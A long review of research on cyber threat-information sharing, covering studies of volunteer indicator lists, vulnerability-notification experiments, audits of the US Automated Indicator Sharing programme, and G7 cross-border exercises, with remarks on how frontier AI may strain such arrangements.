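Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 customers of paid threat intelligence services, who worried much more about false alarms than about missed attacks. They liked small, carefully selected feeds because these save their analysts time. That preference is reasonable for an overworked team, but it gives vendors little reason to improve their coverage. Few of the customers tried to measure what they were missing.

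### A volunteer list during the pandemic

In March 2020, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to fight attacks that exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join, and more than 4,000 people and organisations did within three months. The coalition published a free list of malicious domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues tracked the list from the end of March until July for their 2022 paper, *Helping hands*.

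The coalition admitted 738 people to its main group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of those supplied 90% of the total. This is free riding on a large scale, although some members may have helped in ways the researchers couldn't count, such as by introducing people to each other.

Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the group reached the coalition's list, where they made up little more than 1% of the entries. Most of the other entries came from security companies. To keep mistakes off the list, the organisers automated their checks and accepted a domain without further review only if at least ten VirusTotal scanners had already flagged it as malicious.

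The rule kept false alarms low, but sharing a domain that ten scanners already recognise adds little new information. Before the organisers automated the checks, up to 73% of the domains on the much shorter list had names related to the pandemic. Over the whole period, only 2.6% did, less than the 2.8% that contained "whatsapp". The coalition later built a tool that let members review submissions themselves, but by then most members had lost interest.

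To find out whether the list helped anyone, Bouwman and colleagues checked when domain registrars had disabled each listed domain and when Google had begun warning browser users about it. For 58.4% of the listed domains, at least one of these had happened before the domain appeared on the list. For pandemic-related domains, the figure was only 25.1%. The list was therefore most useful for the new kind of threat that the coalition had set out to cover.

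The coalition's list was easy to observe in use at Quad9, a free service that looks up internet addresses for its users and refuses to look up malicious domains. At one point before Quad9 adopted the list in May 2020, it was blocking only 30% of the listed domains. Afterwards, it blocked nearly all of them.

The list probably did not give people new protection against all of the other 41.6% of domains. In a sample of 250 newly listed domains that the researchers visited within four hours, 71% were already unavailable. The attackers may have abandoned them, or the companies hosting the sites may have taken them down, which the researchers' other data would not show. Some attackers may also have hidden their sites from the researchers.

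Pooling data can still help when the sources overlap little. According to Bouwman and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues found that exchanging data between Google services could have more impact than the services' separate defences. But that was an experiment within one company, without the coalition's difficulty in deciding which strangers to believe.

### Scoring what members contribute

The coalition's difficulty was one of quality control. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, proposed that sharing groups score contributions by their quality instead of counting them. Their score combines four things:

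- correctness, meaning that details such as the name given to a piece of malware are right;
- relevance to the other members;
- utility, meaning how well the details supplied help others to recognise the attack;
- uniqueness, meaning that the indicator differs from those the group already has.

Each receives a weight, and a member's score is the weighted average over everything it submits. Suppose one bank sends 1,000 indicators with an average score of 0.2 and another sends 50 with an average of 0.9. The first bank shares 20 times as many indicators, but the second ranks far higher on quality. A group that rewards members for quality therefore has less reason to worry about receiving large amounts of useless data. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on antivirus companies' results from VirusTotal and found that it could identify poor contributions that a simple count would have rewarded.

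Their method judges an indicator by looking it up in a trusted reference collection. If the indicator isn't there, a machine-learning program predicts the right answer from similar cases. This works for familiar malware, but the score is least reliable for attacks unlike anything in the collection, the kind members most need to hear about. The coalition had the same problem with its ten scanners. A sharing group could partly avoid this problem by publishing new, unconfirmed indicators separately, clearly labeled, and letting each recipient decide whether to block them or only watch for them. The coalition published an unconfirmed list for a while, then dropped it to reduce false alarms.

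### Does a larger group work faster?

Gillard and colleagues studied Luxembourg's MISP platform to test whether a larger community describes threats more quickly. By February 2022, 485 organisations had contributed 39,639 "events", each describing one threat. Here too, contributions were very uneven, with ten organisations supplying two-thirds of the events.

Members had marked 22,423 of the events as complete. Gillard and colleagues measured the time from each of these events' creation to its last edit, and used a regression to estimate how this time varied with several factors at once. Their results imply that a comparable event took about 21% less time when the platform had twice as many members, and about 35% less when the organisation that created it had already completed twice as many events. Events with more indicators took longer, and events that reused more material from earlier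 ones took less time.

A plausible explanation for this is that MISP suggests matches from finished events when someone starts a new one. An analyst who enters the address of an attacker's server may learn at once that another member saw it last year, and what malware it was distributing. With more members, there are more finished events to match against, and a better chance that somebody has already done part of the work.

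However, the evidence that size itself helps is weak. The number of members grew at an almost constant rate from 2015, so the regression cannot easily separate the effect of size from other changes over time. If better software or more automation made everyone faster over the same years, the effect would look like a benefit of size. Gillard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish causality.

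The time measure may also exaggerate the improvement. Members could have edited an event from 2012 at any time in the next ten years, but an event from January 2022 had at most a few weeks before the data ended. Recent events would therefore tend to look faster even if members worked no faster. A fairer test would count only edits in the first 30 days of each event, or compare events that many members worked on with similar events from the same month that only one member handled.

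### From a shared indicator to a prevented attack

Even a large number of shared items does not show that sharing prevented any attacks. Most of the researchers above could see only what went into the feeds. Li and colleagues note that a company would ideally measure how a feed changes its exposure to risk, but this requires access to the company's daily security work.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, followed indicators further than earlier studies did. They submitted program files containing network addresses they could recognise later, then tracked how security companies extracted, shared and acted on those addresses. Once a company passed on an address, somebody almost always acted to disrupt the apparent threat. But some companies shared only part of what they extracted, and a few "bottleneck"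 companies delayed sharing by hours or days.

This result is encouraging because it suggests that shared indicators often lead to action. It doesn't show that sharing prevents attacks, since the researchers planted the threats and no victim was in danger. Blocking an address is also much easier than patching a payment system, so the result probably doesn't apply to warnings about software flaws.

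### How far this carries over to frontier AI

All these studies concern indicators, so they give little guidance on how well groups share test results for AI models or details of unpatched flaws, the two kinds of information that frontier AI makes most urgent. Even for indicators, their figures may soon be out of date, though the case for this is so far mostly inference.

If attackers use models to produce a different version of their malware for each victim, two vendors could track the same attacker equally well and have no file fingerprints in common. Overlap between their feeds would then fall even if the feeds were as good as before. Comparing the vendors' descriptions of the attacker's methods would make more sense, though these are harder to match automatically.

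The useful life of an indicator would matter more as well. Li and colleagues compared what the same feeds listed in 2016 and 2018. In three feeds of malware servers, more than 40% of the 2018 entries had also been listed in 2016, while nearly all the feeds of hijacked machines had no entries in common with their 2016 versions. The malware servers may have stayed dangerous for two years, or the providers may have failed to remove dead ones. To find out which, researchers would have to record when each server last took part in an attack, because the feeds alone don't show this. If the useful life of an indicator shrinks to a day or two, even the typical delay of the scanning feeds would be too long.

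Models also let people write professional-looking false reports with little effort. An open group like the coalition, which did not check its members' stated affiliations, would be an easy target. If security companies act on nearly every address that others pass on, as Galloway and colleagues' result suggests, a convincing false report might get a harmless server blocked. Stricter checking is the obvious defence, but the coalition's experience shows that it can easily filter out reports of new threats along with false ones.

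Defenders can use models to turn the prose that Jin and colleagues found in so many entries into machine-readable fields. This would save a lot of work, but it could make agreement between sources misleading. If two vendors' models summarise the same blog post and it gives a wrong address, both feeds will contain that address, and a bank may take the match as independent confirmation. Preventing this would require each entry to record where the information came from and whether anyone had observed the attack directly.

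## What experiments show about whether warnings lead to repairs

Researchers have tested whether warnings lead to repairs by warning some owners of vulnerable or infected systems, leaving others unwarned for a while, and comparing how many in each group fixed the problem.

A control group of unwarned owners is essential because many owners repair their systems without a warning. In 2013, researchers and security specialists campaigned to fix time servers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. The number of vulnerable servers fell by more than 92% in three months (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019, *Tell Me You Fixed It*). Without a randomly chosen control group, it is hard to tell how much of that fall the campaign caused.

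Comparing recipients of warnings with non-recipients can be biased if the recipients chose to be warned. For example, *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) studied hosting companies that had asked for data on malware on their networks, and these companies are probably more diligent than those that didn't ask. Assigning warnings at random avoids this bias, so these experiments give stronger evidence about cause and effect than any of the studies of shared indicators.

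### What a good warning contains

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment from autumn 2011 in which the people responsible for websites reported as spreading malware received a detailed notice, a minimal one or none. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. The gap was about the same at both points, so the detailed notices seem to have had nearly all their effect within the first day. Minimal notices did about as well as none, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

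A sender's reputation may matter less than how detailed the report is. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes an experiment in which researchers sent 480 reports about infected websites, each in the name of an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again increased cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation did. With so few reports split among three senders, they could easily have missed a small effect.

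A larger experiment followed the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory and became public on 7 April 2014. Three weeks later, researchers found about 4,600 network contacts whose servers were still vulnerable and split nearly all of them at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before they emailed the second group, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. A contact counted as soon as it had patched one server, so these figures are a poor measure of how many machines became safe.

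Seventeen of the recipients answered a survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed and begun repairs before the email came. Most of the servers they had missed were ones they didn't control or ones their own scans had overlooked. The email gave them a list of machines. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a warning can be useful even when its subject is already in the news, if it tells recipients which machines to check.

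The emails were also late, going out three weeks after Heartbleed became public. On networks the researchers monitored, someone had tried to exploit it in less than 22 hours. The emails could protect only those whom attackers hadn't yet reached, and the researchers did not measure how many there were.

### Direct warnings and relayed ones

An agency that finds vulnerable machines abroad can warn their owners directly or ask the other country's response team to pass the warning on. Two experiments from 2016 compared these routes, with conflicting results.

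In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li (not the Li of the threat-feed study), Durumeric and colleagues studied warnings about three problems: industrial control systems open to anyone on the internet, firewalls that left newer internet addresses (IPv6) less protected than older ones, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. The researchers emailed some network operators directly. For others, they wrote to the national response team or asked US-CERT, the American team, to pass the information to its counterparts.

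In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building sites, with flaws that were already public. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws the researchers had found themselves, which the owners presumably didn't know about. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five equal groups. In January 2016 they warned four of the groups, each through a different channel. They then sent reminders and counted repairs after about a month.

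| Route | Firewall errors, after 2 days (Li and colleagues) | Industrial systems, after 2 days (Li and colleagues) | WordPress flaws, after a month (Stock and colleagues) | New website flaws, after a month (Stock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct email | 9.8% | 6.8% | 25.1% to 26.5% | 11.4% to 13.5% |
| Through the hosting company | – | – | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Through national teams (and, for the websites, two international groups) | 3.1% | 1.7% | 25.9% | 16.8% |
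| Through US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% | – | – |
| No warning | – | – | 23.3% | 2.2% |

(The percentages in the two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues counted an operator if it had fixed at least one machine, while Stock and colleagues counted websites.)

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, direct emails clearly worked better than the other routes. After two weeks, operators who had received a detailed email were three times as likely as unwarned operators to have fixed an industrial system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall. The firewall comparison is weaker because the researchers had to warn everyone before a related paper came out, so they used the weeks before the warnings as the baseline instead of an unwarned group. Even the best method led no more than 18% of operators to fix anything. No route made a measurable difference to repairs of the flood-amplifying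 servers.

US-CERT's group did no better than operators who received no warning. The researchers suspect that US-CERT never passed the information on, and one national team confirmed that it had received nothing. Of the national teams that the researchers contacted directly, some warned operators, while others seem to have ignored the message.

Stock and colleagues found no such advantage for direct emails. All four routes did better than the control group, and none was significantly better than all the others. For the new flaws, the relayed route had the most repairs, at 31 of 185 sites. One outside supplier fixed a script that several sites used, which accounted for two of those repairs and seven across the two groups with direct emails.

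The results conflict partly because many of the direct emails to website owners never arrived. The researchers wrote to standard addresses such as "webmaster" at each site, and for half of the WordPress sites in that group, every email bounced. For another group, they tried the address in each site's registration record, but 19% of the WordPress sites had none. Across all four routes, recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 reports. When someone opened a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%.

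Besides national teams, the relayed route included FIRST and Ops-T, a vetted circle also known as OpSec Trust. Ops-T accounted for 36 of the 70 reports about new flaws that people on this route opened. Of the 20 national teams, 18 replied, but ten of those never opened a report. One of the more active teams sent its warnings out on Mondays, although the researchers had written to it on a Thursday.

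Suppose a relay forwards a warning with probability *p*, and the owner then acts on it with probability *a*. If the owner would act on a direct warning with probability *d*, the relay is better only when

*p* × *a* > *d*.

To get more repairs made than a foreign stranger who writes to owners directly, a national team that forwards half of the warnings it receives therefore has to be more than twice as persuasive. This is possible, since the team may have the right telephone number and writes in the owner's language. When Li and colleagues translated their firewall warnings into German and Dutch, the translations did worse than the English versions. Several recipients suspected phishing because they didn't expect an American university to write to them in their own language. A German agency writing to German owners would be unlikely to raise that suspicion.

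Trust between the sender and the relay may also raise *p*. The researchers in the website experiment worked at a German university that had dealt with the German national team before, and that team seemed more willing to forward their warnings. This is consistent with the finding on sender reputation, because a website owner can check his own site, whereas a relay has to vouch for a message about somebody else's. The G7 agencies know each other far better than the researchers knew most of the teams they contacted, so the agencies should forward a larger share of each other's warnings, although neither experiment tested warnings between governments.

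But reaching the right person isn't always enough. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why most systems stay unpatched after a warning (*Didn't You Hear Me?*). Çetin and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that even letters and phone calls often led to no repair.

### Warnings that are hard to ignore

Besides sending emails, an internet provider can quarantine a customer's connection, which redirects the customer from almost any website to a page explaining the problem and how to fix it. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomized experiment on a European provider's customers who had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected equipment such as cameras.

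| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Sent an email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantined the connection and sent an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The email made no detectable difference compared with the control group, though its 77% success rate would have looked excellent on its own. Restarting a device removes Mirai, and people often switch their equipment off and on, so infections can clear without a warning. Quarantine helped, but the groups were small, and its advantage over doing nothing was about seven customers in 40.

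The cleanup also lasted. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only 5% had another infection in the next five months. The researchers couldn't explain why so few did. Attackers reinfected similar devices in the laboratory within minutes, and many customers had run antivirus software on their computers to fix the problem, which doesn't clean an infected camera.

The same team studied 1,688 customers of a European provider who had vulnerable but uninfected devices. The study was a natural experiment. The provider sent warnings for these flaws on only one day a week and had limited room in quarantine, so chance largely determined which treatment each customer got. About 87% of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 75% of those who only got an email and 53% of those who heard nothing.

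The groups formed by luck were not entirely alike. Nearly 30% of the unwarned customers had appeared in the vulnerability scans only once, compared with under 1% of the warned ones. This is probably because a device that is often online is more likely to be detected on a day when the provider sends warnings. Many of the apparent repairs among unwarned customers may therefore have been devices that someone had unplugged or taken elsewhere. If so, the effect of a warning was larger than the measured effect.

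Most quarantined customers could release themselves by filling in a form, and 86% of those who did had fixed the problem. Quarantine therefore seems to work without being very strict. It makes the message almost impossible to miss and gives the customer a reason to act, but these studies don't show which matters more. However, about 11% of the warned customers complained about the disruption, and 16% refused to make the repair because they wanted to keep using the device as before.

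For a bank, the closest equivalent to disconnection is probably a supervisor asking it to confirm by a set date that it has made the repair, since no one will cut a bank off from the payment system over an unpatched server. A bank with a named security contact will see the warning anyway, so the supervisor would mainly add pressure to act.

### The list of known exploited vulnerabilities

The United States already combines warnings with deadlines. Since 2021, CISA, its cyber security agency, has published a list of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used. Federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date, while private companies can use the list to decide what to patch first.

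It is hard to tell how much the list helps. According to a figure attributed to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the rate of full remediation fell from 38% to 26%. Even if that is right, organisations may not have become less diligent. If they fixed 38 of 100 flaws in one year and 39 of 150 in the next, the rate would fall by that much even though they had fixed one more flaw. The mix of organisations or flaws could also have changed. The rate also excludes partial repairs, so a company that had patched 99 of its 100 affected machines would not count as having fully remediated the flaw.

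A rise in the rate wouldn't prove that the list works either. CISA adds a flaw because attackers are using it, and by then the software's maker and the press are often urging people to patch too. The deadlines bind only federal agencies, so a better test would compare how much agencies and companies with the same software speed up after a listing. If agencies speed up more, the deadline probably explains some of the difference.

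### When the warnings come by the hundred

Researchers in these experiments usually told owners about one flaw, or a few at most, and still struggled to reach them. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contacts at scale as a continuing challenge now that there are more flaws and more people to tell. If frontier models find hundreds of flaws in a bank's software, delivering the warnings will be a smaller problem than making the repairs. Yong and his co-authors write that unpatched software has become the leading way in for attackers in many incidents, so repairs are already lagging.

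Detailed warnings would probably also help a bank with hundreds of flaws to deal with, which needs to know which machines are affected even more than the Heartbleed recipients did. A model can write such instructions with little effort. In the 2016 experiment on network operators, the best warnings led an extra 11% of contacts to act, but the size of the effect would probably differ for the bank, because those operators weren't choosing among 300 warnings.

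The experiments also could not detect whether a warning about one flaw led staff to postpone work on another. Researchers who track only the first flaw would record a success even if this happened. Operators of flood-amplifying servers may have grown tired of warnings, since they had already been the target of several campaigns and showed no measurable response to another. But these may instead have been the operators who never respond to anyone.

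A sharing group could test what works under these conditions. Suppose it has 400 member banks and sends all of them the same full list of new flaws each month, so that no bank misses a warning. It also sends half the banks, chosen at random, a shortlist of the ten most urgent flaws, with instructions for finding the affected machines and the results of other members' patch tests. In a separate random draw, it chooses half the banks to phone three days later and ask what they have done. This creates four groups of 100, and for each measure the sharing group can compare the 200 banks that received it with the 200 that did not. After six months, it extends whatever worked to all its members.

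The main outcome would be the share of banks that fix the most urgent flaw within 14 days. If 40% do so without the shortlist, the group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 54%. The group should also count repairs to flaws not on the shortlist, to see whether banks were only fixing listed flaws instead of others. A year later, it could check which flaws attackers had used and whether the shortlist had included them.

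Some of this would be harder than in the earlier experiments because outsiders can't scan a bank's internal systems. The group would have to rely on members' own patching records and check a sample of them. Banks that share an IT supplier would also have to be in the same arm of the experiment, since the supplier patches for all of them. If 400 banks depended on 100 suppliers, the experiment's statistical power would be closer to that of one with 100 members than one with 400.

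The G7 authorities could test relayed warnings in a similar way. Seven countries are too few to divide into groups, but the authorities could randomise the warnings instead. Of the warnings that are safe to share more widely, the agency that finds the problem would send a random half to the foreign banks' security contacts and their national team at the same time, and the other half only to the national team. The national teams would need to log when they forwarded each warning, because the researchers in 2016 could only guess at this from the reports people opened and the repairs they made.

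## What audits, interviews and exercises show about sharing organisations

Researchers who send out warnings can count how many problems get fixed, but they usually have to guess why a national team forwarded one warning and ignored another. Auditors can demand such an organisation's records to see how it works. US government auditors have repeatedly examined Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the programme through which government and company computers exchange threat indicators.

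### Automated Indicator Sharing under audit

CISA, the US cyber security agency within the Department of Homeland Security, runs AIS. The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has reviewed the programme about every two years.

| Year of audit | Years reviewed | Participants | Indicators | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2017–18 | Up | Up | Participants share too little; upgrades unfinished; too few staff |
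| 2022 | 2019–20 | Federal up by over 15%, others by 13% | Up, by CISA's own count | Information often too poor to act on |
| 2024 | 2021–22 | Down from 304 (in 2020) to 135 | Down 93% from 2020 | No plan for recruiting and keeping contributors; gaps in spending records |

DHS OIG (2020) found that CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme had grown in both participants and indicators. It recommended that CISA improve quality by getting participants to share more, finishing its system upgrades and hiring staff for training and outreach. DHS OIG (2022) found more growth but only "limited progress" on quality. After interviewing federal agencies and companies that used AIS, the auditors concluded that its information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing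 system*.

The main thing missing from AIS indicators was context. A bank that receives only an internet address doesn't know whether it belongs to a criminal's server or to a hosting company with thousands of innocent customers. AIS left recipients to check the indicators themselves. Federal agencies could filter out some of the doubtful ones, but other recipients might lack the expertise or the tools, according to HSToday.

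In 2022 the inspector general made nearly the same recommendations as in 2020. The department agreed with them and pointed out that it had launched a new version of the system, AIS 2.0, after the auditors' fieldwork.

By then, however, participation in AIS was falling, and it reached its lowest level since 2017. According to The Record, the inspector general said this was because CISA had no outreach strategy "to recruit and retain data producers" and "a key Federal agency" had stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

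AIS lost 56% of its participants but 93% of its indicators, and the auditors attributed the drop in indicators largely to the one agency. A programme with about 300 members could therefore lose most of its content through a single member's decision. Other groups run the same risk. On Luxembourg's MISP platform, for example, ten organisations supplied two-thirds of the events.

It is unclear how much protection the recipients lost. A bank may hardly have noticed if most of the missing indicators were duplicates or had no context, but the loss could have been serious if the agency had been passing on what it knew about foreign spies. A count of indicators can't distinguish these cases, so the growth reported in the first two audits was also poor evidence that AIS was working.

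In reply to the 2024 audit, CISA promised to work on recruitment and its spending plans. It was also having AIS independently evaluated and looking at alternatives, according to SC Media. The evaluation had not settled the future of AIS by the next audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). That audit was dated 26 September 2025, four days before the law underpinning the programme first expired. The inspector general warned that the lack of a final plan for AIS could hinder CISA in sharing threat information.

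### What auditors count

In 2020, 2022 and 2025, the inspector general found that the department had met the law's basic requirements for information sharing. Between the 2022 and 2025 findings, AIS was found to have lost more than half its participants. An agency can meet the requirements by having written policies, a working channel and guidance for companies, even if no one uses the channel.

A separate audit by the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies found that sharing within the government had improved in 2021 and 2022, the years in which AIS collapsed, though some agencies still met obstacles (Government Executive, *Watchdog finds ‘sufficient’ cyber threat sharing at agencies, but barriers remain*, 2024). Both findings could be right, because agencies may have moved from AIS to other channels, such as direct contact or classified networks. That would have worked for the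 agencies but not for the small companies that had only AIS. An audit of whether sharing has declined therefore has to measure what recipients get as well as how much a channel carries.

According to a lawyers' commentary on JD Supra, the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that some important federal agencies still had work to do on information sharing, and several of these were moving towards regulation in the meantime. Compulsory reports will bring such agencies more information, but AIS's recipients already had plenty of indicators and too little explanation. More information probably won't improve an agency's warnings if the agency can't explain what it already receives.

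Audits also come late. The 2022 report, published in August, covered 2019 and 2020, so its newest figures were about 20 months old. That delay is tolerable for a programme that changes slowly, but less so for a group dealing with frontier AI threats. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would double about four times in 20 months, so an audit with the same delay would judge a sharing group by how it coped with much weaker attackers than it faced by the time the audit was published.

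The most recent American audit covers the Treasury, which co-chairs the G7 Cyber Expert Group. *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Treasury OIG, April 2026) reviewed the department's policies and sharing activities in 2023 and 2024, and looked for barriers to sharing indicators. Audits of this kind mainly examine the organisation that sends the information.

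In May 2026, Sweden's financial supervisor reported on 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading platforms, the kinds of firms that warnings are meant to protect. It found that many fell short of the EU's rules on digital resilience. Their weak points included crisis and recovery plans, according to Colliander. On 29 September, the supervisor began a deeper review, including visits to firms, of how they protect themselves against attacks that use advanced AI. Neither review is about information sharing as such, but a bank without a workable crisis plan will struggle to use even an excellent warning, and auditing the organisation that sent the warning would not reveal that problem.

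An auditor could examine both senders and recipients by tracing individual warnings. Suppose the auditor picks 50 warnings at random from last year and follows each to four recipients, which gives 200 deliveries. For each delivery, the auditor checks whether the information was new to the recipient, whether it was correct, and whether anyone acted on it before attackers could use the flaw. If 30 deliveries pass every test, the group's success rate is about 15%, regardless of how many indicators it sent. The work would be slow, and recipients outside the government would have to agree to it. But inspectors general already have access to the senders' logs, which academic researchers mostly lack.

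### Interviews and the people they miss

The AIS auditors learned about the lack of context by asking users. Interviews can reveal problems like this that no log would show, but most people who agree to talk about a sharing group still take part in it.

Surveying only the remaining members could be misleading. AIS had 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022. Suppose that 100 of the original participants found the service useful, and that the 169 who left did not. (The 100 is invented, and the 169 ignores newcomers.) A survey in 2022 would find that 74% of participants were satisfied, although only 33% of the original members were. A study of why the programme shrank should therefore start with the organisations that left.

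The best-known interview study, by Sedenberg and Dempsey, draws on 16 practitioners and experts. Most of what they described was American, and since they have long experience of sharing, they presumably think it worth doing. Sixteen well-placed people are enough to identify the main kinds of group and the trade-offs between them, such as small size against wide reach, but far too few to show how common a problem is or which design protects members best. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 people, all customers of paid threat intelligence services, so their study leaves out organisations that can't afford such services.

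When a group works well, practitioners tend to credit the same features: members know each other personally, they vet newcomers, a neutral party hosts the exchange, and contributors hear what happened to the information they shared. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

**Personal contact** has the best support, because the evidence for it includes what people did as well as what they told interviewers. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, began among people who already knew each other. In the 2016 experiment with vulnerable websites, the German national team seemed more willing to forward warnings from a university it had dealt with before, though this is only one team and it may have been unusually diligent anyway. The sender's name seems to matter less to the person who makes the repair, since the experiment on sender reputation found no effect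 on cleanup.

The same website experiment offers some support for vetting. Members of Ops-T, a closed circle of vetted specialists, opened more of the relayed reports on new flaws than 20 national teams and the global forum FIRST combined. By contrast, the COVID-19 coalition let anyone join, and few people in its main group for submitting indicators ever submitted one. But vetting may not explain the difference. People who make the effort to join a closed circle are probably keener to begin with, and the coalition's members were volunteers during a pandemic. Opening a report also doesn't mean the website gets repaired, and relaying reports in the experiment produced no clear advantage in repairs.

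The case for a neutral host rests almost entirely on what people say in interviews. Sedenberg and Dempsey heard about wariness of American agencies, which suggests that hosts working alongside intelligence agencies are at a disadvantage. AIS, a government service, lost over half its participants, but the auditors blamed poor outreach rather than distrust of the government. FS-ISAC, an industry-run organisation, had thousands of members when AIS had a few hundred. This comparison is weak evidence too, because the two offer different services and membership doesn't show how much anyone shares.

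**Feedback to contributors** plausibly helps keep them involved, but this is almost untested. The COVID-19 coalition published few of the domains that its members submitted through their group, and most members soon lost interest. Telling them early on what became of their work might have kept them involved, but they may instead have lost interest because the pandemic was no longer new.

Feedback would be the easiest of the four to test. A sharing centre could pick half of its contributors at random and tell each one every month how many other members had searched for its indicators and how many had found a match. After six months, the centre could compare what the two halves had contributed. Vetting and hosting are much harder to vary, since a group can't easily stop vetting half its applicants or have two hosts.

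Frontier AI may also strain personal contact more than any other feature of these groups. An analyst can ring a colleague in another country about one dangerous flaw, but not about 20 a day, so a group that relies on friendships for everything would be overwhelmed. Trust between individuals will probably remain useful for deciding which warnings deserve a call, while automated systems share the rest.

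### The G7's cross-border exercises

The G7 Cyber Expert Group uses "cross-border coordination exercises" to rehearse how officials from seven countries would act in the first hours of a serious attack, which membership lists and interviews reveal little about. It held one on 17 April 2024 (Counter Terror Business, *G7 Cyber Expert Group carries out cross-border coordination exercise*, 2024). According to the Banque de France, 23 financial authorities and some private companies took part. The aim was to practise communicating and coordinating their responses to a large cyber attack on financial firms and market infrastructure (the systems that process payments and trades) in every G7 country.

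The group finished the next exercise on 18 May 2026, 25 months later. The scenario was again a large attack on all G7 countries. U.S. Treasury (2026) lists finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities as participants. It does not mention private companies this time, so they may not have taken part.

Little is known about what either exercise achieved. The group used the 2026 exercise to test "key improvements" from earlier simulations and workshops on incident response, recovery and crisis communication. It has not published what these improvements were or whether they worked. Between the two exercises, it published papers on responding to incidents collectively and on reconnecting organisations after an attack. These papers may well reflect what officials learned in 2024, but the group has not said so publicly.

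It has announced only one change, a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently. This is worthwhile because officials change jobs, and someone who joined a ministry in May 2024 could have waited two years for their first exercise.

Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, believes such exercises "improve information sharing among financial authorities" (Bank of Canada, 2026). He may be right, since people who have met in a rehearsal probably find it easier to call each other in a crisis. But the G7 has released no measurements that would show this, such as how long a message took to reach all seven countries in 2024 and in 2026.

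Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of the weak points in the G7's crisis response would help attackers. The group could still publish how many problems each exercise revealed and how many it had fixed by the next one. Outsiders could then tell whether officials were learning from the exercises or meeting the same problems again.

A script also limits what an exercise can test, because participants face only problems that the planners have thought of. Participants also know the date in advance and have set aside the time. In a tabletop exercise, where officials talk through their decisions, an official can say "we would inform the banks" without anyone checking whether the telephone numbers work.

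### Exercises for frontier AI

The day after the second exercise ended, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed that their experts should exchange more information on frontier AI, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). Nothing public suggests the exercise prompted this agreement. The releases on the exercise mention AI only when listing the group's 2025 statement among its recent publications.

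The ministers and central bank governors discussed AI exercises in Bangkok on 15 October. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the next day that they had approved a series of tabletop exercises on the most advanced models, which their deputies had discussed earlier. Participants will simulate AI-driven attacks and test how the financial authorities respond, according to Colliander's article, which draws on a Reuters report of 16 October. A Japanese finance ministry official said the authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions may join, depending on the scenario.

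A Financial Times report described tabletop exercises to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor treated a later communiqué from the French presidency as only partial confirmation of that report, because the passage it quoted mentions collective preparedness but not exercises.

The Financial Times and the Japanese official seem to describe different exercises. Officials can learn from a tabletop exercise that nobody knows who should warn the Italian banks. Ministers who want to know whether a model can break into a bank will need technical tests instead, like those of the AI Security Institute.

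None of these exercises is publicly known to have taken place by early December. Officials had not announced a date when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared on 17 October. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January, so it may run them.

The scenario's writers will have to decide how fast the attack moves. According to the IMF, in more than 70% of cases in 2026 software makers had barely managed to fix a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from the year before. In one set of laboratory tests, frontier models that succeeded in writing an exploit took under an hour on average. If the script gave authorities two days to consult each other, they would be rehearsing a slower crisis than the one ministers are worried about.

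A live drill would test speed better than a discussion would. The organisers could give one authority a fictitious report of a flaw in payment software at 9 a.m. on a Saturday in Tokyo, when it is Friday evening in Washington and the middle of the night in Rome. They could then record when the warning reached each of the other six countries and the first bank in each. If the Italian supervisor heard after 11 hours, the log would show whether the message had waited for a translation, for permission to share it or for someone to wake up, each of which has a different remedy.

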